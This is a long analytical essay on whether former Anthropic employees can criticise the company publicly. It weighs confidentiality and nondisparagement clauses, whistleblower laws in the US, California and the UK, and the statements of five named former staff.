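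Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the price of its chips and the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. Staff who know these figures are almost certainly bound to keep them secret. The chip prices have little to do with safety, but the revenue targets could matter a good deal. If a former employee believed that Anthropic had rushed a release to reach one of these targets, she could say that commercial pressure had made the company careless, but she couldn't give the target or the date, which a journalist would need to check the story.

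### The dispute at Google DeepMind

In early November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were petitioning their managers to release them from a lifelong nondisparagement clause that they felt kept them from discussing the dangers of AI. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* incorrectly called the clause an NDA.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many staff at DeepMind's London lab had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Anthropic was therefore not the only AI company to put such terms into employment contracts, although DeepMind's use of them is not evidence that the practice is good.

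Google had begun to leave the clause out of new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones. It told the Washington Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause after people left. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that an executive gave the company's UK staff a similar assurance that same week. The assurance covered criticism of Google on any subject, whereas Anthropic's promise of July 2024 covered only safety concerns. But it did not release workers from the clause, and it did not protect those who wanted to speak while they still worked there. One employee thought the clause might be unenforceable and that, if so, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

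Breese's article is about Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned on 20 October and then criticised Google in public while the clause still bound her. She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but found the prospect of being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies "different". Her main complaint was about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Newspapers had been reporting on Nimbus for years, partly from leaked documents, so Liguori could argue her case from published sources and mostly needed the freedom to criticise.

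Google's assurance concerned only criticism, so it would be much less useful to a colleague worried about an unpublished test. Another DeepMind employee defended speaking out by saying that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", which is an argument for sharing information. A researcher who left the next day could call a model dangerous without much fear of the nondisparagement clause, but would still need to check any ordinary confidentiality agreement before explaining why.

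### What a contract cannot forbid

The First Amendment right to free speech gives employees little help here, because it restricts governments, and a private company can generally ask a court to enforce a contract. The legal limits on confidentiality duties come from narrower laws, each of which protects certain people who reveal certain things, usually to certain recipients.

An invented case shows how these duties and limits apply together. A researcher in San Francisco tested Anthropic's models for biological risks and left in the autumn of 2026. Her last tests suggested that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Her managers thought the safeguards were good enough and released it. They followed all the company's published procedures and broke no law. She told them she disagreed, and now she wants to give the results to a newspaper.

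| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including former staff | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders, some other frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions, the labor board, the public |
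| California's SB 331 | Employees and people leaving a job | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at developers of the largest models | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA | Workers, including former ones | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and some other matters | Employers and regulators, and the press under stricter conditions |
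| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and substantial dangers | Managers, federal authorities, Congress |

### Federal law in the United States

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that barred witnesses from discussing internal investigations without the legal department's permission. The form's wording alone violated the rule, even though the agency knew of nobody whom it had kept quiet.

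The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made people give up any reward for reporting to the agency. The following year, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the same rule. Anthropic therefore had to comply with it well before its shares began trading on Nasdaq (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

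Since the listing, a second law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, has protected Anthropic's employees from retaliation, and they can't sign that protection away. The listing also gave Anthropic many more shareholders, and it must not lie to them. If the company had told them that none of its models could help an amateur make a virus, the researcher's results would be evidence of a possible securities violation, and she could take them to the SEC. In the example, the company made no such claim. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement mentions its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, but American courts usually find such general statements too vague to mislead an investor.

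Neither law would protect a disclosure to the newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had dismissed two auditors for telling a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that a press story might prompt Congress or a regulator to act. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which do not include the media.

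Her results may also be trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but she doesn't suspect one.

Labor law allows some employees to speak to the press. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 laid-off unionised workers severance in return for promises of confidentiality and nondisparagement. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering such broad terms was illegal, because they would discourage workers from exercising their rights under the National Labor Relations Act.

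The ruling has since weakened. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital on narrower grounds, without endorsing the Board's new reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew his predecessor's guidance on applying the ruling broadly. For most of that year, the Board had too few members to decide cases. The Board had not overruled the decision by early 2026, but a company's lawyers would now have less reason to worry about it.

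Even if *McLaren Macomb* were fully enforced, it would probably not help the researcher. The act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which is different from warning the public about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes, because the leaflets didn't mention their dispute over pay and conditions. If the researcher and her colleagues had complained together that "we had four people doing the work of ten", the complaint might be protected because it is about working conditions, but a warning that "the model can help make a virus" probably isn't. If she had supervised a team, the act might not cover her at all.

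The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit her case better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety even where nobody had broken a law, but not disclosures to newspapers. Employers could not make staff waive its protection. Congress had not passed the bill by early 2026, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

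### California's two laws

SB 331, in force since 2022, limits what employers can put in separation agreements. A clause that restricts what a departing employee may say about workplace conditions must say that they may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". The employer must also tell them that they can consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met this minimum, which suggests that the minimum is too short.

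SB 331 lets an employee disclose information about unlawful conduct to anyone, including a newspaper, but it expressly allows employers to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve such conduct. The researcher believes that Anthropic acted dangerously but legally, so SB 331 doesn't protect her.

SB 53 protects some reports even when the conduct reported is legal. A developer of the largest models can't use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An employee would not need to show that a disaster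 was probable.

This part of SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. She would have qualified while she worked at Anthropic, because testing for biological risks was her job, but a colleague in sales who saw the same results would not have. Her position after leaving is less certain because the law doesn't mention former employees. She could argue that a contract she signed as an employee can't stop her from speaking later about what she learned in the job, but she would be wise to make her report before her last day.

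Anthropic could enforce her confidentiality agreement against her if she sent the results to a newspaper, but not if she sent them to the state attorney general while the law still covered her.

### Britain

She would have had a much better chance if she had worked in Anthropic's London office. Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker reveal information if they reasonably believe that it shows a danger to someone's health or safety and that revealing it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of the law. Section 43J makes any contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, so an employer cannot pay a worker severance to give up this right. Nanda's exception for protected disclosures reflected this rule.

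Speaking to the press is harder to defend legally than speaking to a manager or regulator. She would have to believe that her information was substantially true, and she could not act for personal gain, so she shouldn't accept money from the newspaper. She would normally need to have raised the matter with her employer or an official regulator first, which she did when she told her managers. The disclosure would also have to be reasonable in all the circumstances. A summary of what the model could do would be easier to defend than a transcript that readers could follow as instructions. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the law lets a worker go straight to the press, but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

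The act may also not cover uncertain risks, since it applies to dangers that have occurred, are occurring or are "likely" to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. That case concerned a breach of a legal duty, but the same word appears in the part about health and safety. If the researcher thought there was a 5% chance that the model would help someone start an epidemic, Anthropic could argue that the danger was not likely. She could answer that exposing millions of people to a 5% chance of an epidemic already endangers them. Her answer seems better, since people ordinarily say that a drunk driver endangers others even if nobody gets hurt, but a tribunal might not agree.

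The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit ground for whistleblowing from April 2026. It also provides for cancelling contract terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, though the government planned to bring that part in later. Neither change covers dangers from AI models, so a disclosure about one still has to fit the older categories.

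### Where protection ends

No law clearly allows the researcher in San Francisco to give the results to a newspaper. Anthropic could ask a court to order her to stop, or sue her for damages. She could argue that enforcing the contract would be against public policy, since American courts sometimes refuse to uphold a promise that would harm the public. But judges decide such arguments case by case, and she would not know the outcome until long after the story appeared. Anthropic might well decide not to sue because suing a scientist over a warning about biological weapons would look terrible, but she would be risking her savings on that decision.

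Her safer course is to tell the newspaper that she ran the tests and thought the release was dangerous, but not what she found. She can send the results to the attorney general if SB 53 still covers her. The reporter probably could not get them from the attorney general, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports each year. This might show that somebody had reported a catastrophic danger, but not which model it concerned. SB 53 also does not let the attorney general withdraw a model if the company has complied with the law.

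## Whether former staff speak freely

Former Anthropic employees may legally criticise the company as long as they keep its secrets and never signed one of its old severance agreements. Many other things affect whether they actually criticise it.

"Speaking freely" can mean that no contract forbids a person from criticising the company, that they can criticise it without serious harm to their finances, career or friendships, or that they actually make specific criticisms. People often have one of these without the others. Sofia Liguori criticised Google while a nondisparagement clause still bound her. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign such a clause at OpenAI, but expected this to cost him about $2 million. A former employee who is free in the first two senses may make no criticisms because they are content.

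A criticism is specific if it names a decision, an event or a document, so that Anthropic could confirm or deny it. "Anthropic dropped its promise to pause under certain conditions" is specific, and a listener can look it up, whereas "Anthropic is reckless" is too vague to count.

By early December 2026, at least five former staff had described or criticised Anthropic under their own names.

| Person | Time at Anthropic | Known contractual limits | Possible cost of speaking | Most specific criticism |
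|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Six months, to mid-2022 | Released from both clauses in 2024 | Small: he had no equity, but might have wanted to return | Anthropic lacked clear public positions on advancing AI capabilities |
| Mrinank Sharma | Two to three years, to February 2026 | Confidentiality agreements | Unknown | None |
| Jacob Coxon | Four months, to September 2026 | None known | Small once he had given up his unvested equity | Executives express more fear in private than in the press |
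| Ivan Vendrov | About eight months, to June 2023 | Confidentiality agreements | Unknown | Anthropic pursued routine commercial uses to pay for bigger models |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Nearly two years, to about August 2026 | None known | Probably larger, if he kept vested shares | Anthropic reversed two safety decisions under competitive pressure |

All five probably accepted ordinary confidentiality duties when they joined, although only Sharma and Vendrov have said how these affected what they published.

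### Nanda and Sharma

Only Nanda's statements show what one of Anthropic's concealed clauses had kept someone from saying. After the company released him in July 2024, he wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say. He stood by recommending its safety jobs to friends, but would have been much more hesitant to recommend a team that only made models more capable. He thought Anthropic undervalued clear public positions on such work, especially given how its policies had shifted since the first Claude model. He also found it "totally plausible" that the company did more harm than good, though he would have said the same of almost any important actor in a complicated situation.

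These criticisms are mild, but a researcher choosing between two teams at Anthropic would have wanted to hear them. They are a poor guide to what other signers might say, because Nanda was on good terms with the company.

Sharma was more senior. He had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. On his last day, 9 February 2026, he posted his farewell letter to colleagues on Twitter, and later that week republished it as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He warned in the letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that Anthropic's staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", but he gave no example.

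Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Readers could only guess which of Anthropic's values had given way, and to what. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* also covered Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the same week and gave reasons specific enough for readers to agree or disagree with. In a New York Times essay, she objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained how a company could use people's conversations about their health and relationships to manipulate them.

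A footnote to Sharma's letter partly explains this. He had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and the other on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wrote that he would have liked to share them, "but I am bound by internal confidentiality agreements". The footnote is the clearest public statement by a former Anthropic employee that a contract prevents them from disclosing something. Landymore mentioned the letter's footnotes but not this one.

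The agreements explain why Sharma withheld the documents, but not why he was so vague. He could probably have written that speed had mattered more than testing, if he thought so, without breaching a confidentiality duty. He may not have wanted to attack people he liked. In the letter he thanked his colleagues for their kindness, and in another footnote he recalled reading a poem to three of them on a team retreat. He then announced a period of silence, which he said he had intended all along, and said he hoped to study poetry.

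### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". TechSpot quoted him as saying that the stakes were "well-understood" at Anthropic, but that staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

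*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not say it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. The day after his post, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

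In the most widely read resignation from Anthropic, Coxon judged the company severely but alleged almost nothing about what it had done. The exception was a claim about how its leaders talk. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Only an insider could report this, but he named nobody, so outsiders can't check it.

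Coxon had also had little time to see anything. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, correctly reported that Coxon's three years of research covered both companies, but Fortune's headline for the article said he quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cited a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, and noted that critics said six weeks. Four months fits better with Coxon's statement that he left two months before his first shares would have vested, since employees have to stay for six months to receive any.

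Giving up those shares made him more credible. Critics often accuse AI researchers of exaggerating the danger to make their companies' products seem powerful, and Coxon could answer, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't hoping for a job at another lab. With no Anthropic shares and only four months of friendships there, he had much less to lose than most of his former colleagues.

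He has kept talking since then. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people had gathered to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones.

### Vendrov and Zarkesh

Vendrov, who had said in July 2024 that he was under no nondisparagement agreement, published a memoir, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, on 26 October 2026 (Vendrov, 2026). It covers October 2022 to May 2023. He warns that it is one junior employee's experience and that he reconstructed the dialogue from memory. He changed some pronouns and other details that might identify people. He mostly chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembered them best and partly because sharing them did not go against "the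 spirit of the confidentiality agreements I signed".

Vendrov's memoir contains much more first-hand detail than Sharma's or Coxon's statements. A recruiter asked him whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, mentioning that all the founders had done so, and he couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on his answer. Anthropic had told him that he could help set its strategy for beneficial uses of AI, but he found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise more money and train bigger models. When he complained to his manager that he couldn't work on projects he believed in, the manager told him to work longer hours so that he could do those too.

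Vendrov also praised his colleagues as brilliant and the leaders as very responsive to criticism. He recalled that after the company brought in a chef to serve unlimited sushi, one of the founders wrote to staff that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

A month later, Shaya Zarkesh wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), the most specific public criticism of Anthropic's strategy by someone who worked there recently. In the letter, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he says he joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left after almost two years, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

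Zarkesh argued that Anthropic had gradually talked itself into racing. He said it was unsure at first whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He gave two examples of Anthropic abandoning safety policies because of competition. It removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models. Ending the arrangement would presumably have made misuse easier to investigate.

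Zarkesh also blamed Anthropic's distrust of its rivals. If the company justifies its speed by saying that nobody else can safely lead, its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of everyone else. 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, added that he criticised Dario Amodei for giving an important safety disclosure by OpenAI only one sentence in an essay. Zarkesh had once described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind", but hadn't realised at the time that its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies.

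In his letter, Zarkesh praised Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, and its recent decisions to bring in outside evaluators, delay its next large training run and move many researchers to safety work. He was confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world. This praise makes his criticism more persuasive, because he doesn't seem to hold a grudge.

Both of the reversed policies that Zarkesh named were already public. He added an insider's opinion of the reasons for them, which is useful but hard to check. Vendrov published facts that outsiders couldn't have learned otherwise, but they were more than three years old and dated from when about forty people worked in the office. None of the five revealed a new fact about the safety of a current model, such as a failed test or an ignored warning. They may not have known of any, but one might also expect people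 who can criticise a company but can't reveal its secrets to rely on public decisions and personal experience, as these accounts do.

Other former staff have spoken less openly. Three of them and two people familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Nolan did not name the sources of this claim. If the three asked for anonymity, they presumably thought that speaking openly would harm them, but the harm could have been a lost friendship, a lost job reference or a lawsuit.

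### Employees who agreed with Coxon

Some of the frankest statements after Coxon's resignation came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

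Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said the companies continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, and that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

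Hubinger, Marks and Benton presumably had more to lose than Coxon, because they still worked at Anthropic and probably had unvested shares. At first sight, their replies are strong evidence that people can criticise the company without fear.

But most of what they said was close to Anthropic's own position, and an employee takes a fairly small risk in repeating a warning that the chief executive accepts. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a spokesperson responded to Coxon's resignation by telling CNBC that Anthropic had always been open about the unprecedented risks. Two months before Coxon resigned, some of Anthropic's founders had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in signing an open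 letter that asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Five days after he resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan was bolder, because it concerned the company's work and his own field. A harder test would be a current employee publicly saying something that Anthropic's leaders reject, such as that a particular model was unsafe to release or that Amodei had misled the staff. Hubinger, Marks and Benton made no such accusation, though they may not have had one to make.

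### Why there was little criticism before 2026

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) said that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes" and that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. The next day, Huamani reported for the Associated Press that both companies had seen high-profile resignations over safety. Sharma's departure supports Huamani, but Fortune's remark is fair overall. Before September 2026, Anthropic had faced no complaint like Jan Leike's in May 2024 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

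The simplest explanation is that most people who left were satisfied with how Anthropic behaved. Many had joined because they thought it was more responsible than its rivals, and even the critics among the five praised a good deal about it. OpenAI's staff also had more to complain about in those years, including the company's threats to take away their vested equity.

Zarkesh's letter makes this explanation less comforting. He wrote that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left. He spent the next three months in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, and became more convinced of the doubts that had led him to leave. Vendrov described a similar experience inside the company. He had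 a strong feeling that Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered, but he kept losing the arguments, so he decided he needed better ones. Someone in this state would sincerely tell a journalist that they had no serious criticism.

Few people may have left Anthropic, as Zarkesh thought. A company that is small or growing quickly has few former employees compared with its current staff. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10% of employees leave each year and 2% of those publicly criticise the company. With an average of 500 employees, 50 would leave in a year and one would criticise it. With an average of 3,000, 300 would leave and six would criticise it, even if nobody had become angrier or freer to speak. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees by December 2026, so at least some of the increase in criticism that year probably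 came from growth.

A hidden nondisparagement clause certainly kept Nanda quiet, because he could not have published his criticisms before he was released from it. But if such clauses had been holding back many people, some of them would probably have come forward after July 2024, when McCandlish said that signers could admit to having signed. Nanda appears to be the only one who did so publicly. This is moderate evidence that the clauses were not the main reason for former staff's silence, though it would be stronger if it were clear that every signer knew about the permission.

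Vendrov's case also counts against nondisparagement clauses as a general explanation for former staff's silence. He had no such clause, yet waited more than three years to publish his memoir. People can take a long time to work out what they think, or to find the courage or time to write it down. The clauses are an even weaker explanation for the silence of people who left after October 2024, because Anthropic had by then promised that any such clause would allow safety criticism.

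Former staff may have seemed silent partly because few people noticed what they said. Lichtenberg compared the reach of three resignation posts that gave similar warnings. Sharma's drew about 1 million views, Leike's 6.1 million and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggested that public anger about data centres had prepared the audience for Coxon. He also pointed out that a claim can spread simply because people keep seeing it, so its reach is weak evidence of whether it is true. For the same reason, a resignation post's small readership is weak evidence of whether former staff were afraid to speak.

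### Shares, careers and friendships

A former employee who owns Anthropic shares has a financial reason not to hurt the company, even without a contract. At the offer price of $83 a share in the November 2026 listing, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, as Fore reported, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders held more than $100 million each. Most employees held less than the average, because early employees own far more than recent ones.

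Suppose a former employee's criticism lowers the share price by 0.1%. Someone with $40 million in shares loses $40,000, and someone with $1 million loses $1,000. Neither would notice, since the price rose more than 26% between the offering and the end of November. The criticism would have to lower the price by 5% for the person with $40 million to lose $2 million, which is about what Kokotajlo expected to give up at OpenAI.

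An opinion piece is very unlikely to lower the value of Anthropic's shares, but proof that the company had hidden a dangerous test result from its investors might. Holding shares therefore does little to discourage the criticisms that former staff have made, and much more to discourage the rare disclosure that outsiders would most want to hear. OpenAI's threat, by contrast, put all of a person's vested equity at stake, however trivial their complaints.

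Shares can also influence people without any calculation, because someone whose family's wealth is mostly in one company will tend to find reasons to think well of it. The charitable pledges Vendrov described reduce the selfish motive, since someone who has pledged two-thirds of their shares keeps only a third of any gain or loss. But the rest of any loss falls on causes they care about, and an altruistic person may find that harder to accept than losing their own money.

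The listing may eventually make some former staff freer to speak. Newly listed companies usually make staff wait several months before selling their shares, but after that a former employee can sell everything and no longer have a financial interest in the company's reputation. Anyone who was staying quiet because of their shares would then have less reason to, though they might have lost interest in the subject by then.

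Hopes of future work are harder to measure. Nanda thought he might return to Anthropic, which gave him some reason to be tactful. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and Sharma hoped to study poetry, so neither needed to please a future employer at an AI lab. That freedom may have made them more outspoken, but their views could also explain their career plans, since someone who thinks the industry is endangering everyone has good reason both to leave it and to criticise it.

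People about to join the company have similar reasons for tact. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explaining why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025) disclosed that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Nothing suggests that the company asked for changes, but most people would write more carefully if they knew their next employer's communications staff would read the draft.

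Friendships with colleagues probably affect what former staff say more than whether they speak. Vendrov disguised his colleagues' identities, and Zarkesh addressed his letter to his former colleagues. Both criticised the company's direction but not the people they had worked beside. Zarkesh did criticise Amodei by name, but softened this by praising his motives. An account of which manager overruled which safety researcher would be more useful to outsiders, but much more painful to write when those people are friends.

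### Why the known cases can't settle the question

The five people in the table are known because they spoke. Nobody has a list of the former employees who said nothing, and the public record doesn't show whether they kept quiet because they were satisfied, afraid or busy.

The known cases are especially poor evidence about the severance agreements. Coxon, Sharma and Zarkesh all chose to leave, so Anthropic may never have offered them severance, and it did not offer Vendrov any. Only Nanda is known to have signed a nondisparagement clause, and he spoke after Anthropic had released him from it. No one is therefore known to have criticised the company while still bound by such a clause, and a bound person who wanted to criticise it but kept quiet would be unlikely to appear in the record.

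Another invented example shows how much this could hide. Suppose 100 people leave a company. Eighty resign without severance, and four of them (5%) criticise the company publicly. The other 20 lose their jobs, sign a nondisparagement clause in exchange for severance and keep quiet. If 5% of them would otherwise have spoken too, the clause has prevented one criticism out of five. If people who lose their jobs are angrier and 30% of them would have spoken, it has prevented six out of ten. Outsiders see the same four critics in both cases, and all four can truthfully say that nobody tried to silence them.

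More resignation letters would not fix this, because they would mostly come from the same kind of people. A public appeal like the one in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* would help more, and would work better at Anthropic, where people still bound by an agreement may answer too. If most former employees answered, including those who lost their jobs, outsiders would learn how many had signed, but they would still have to ask those who hadn't why they had kept quiet.
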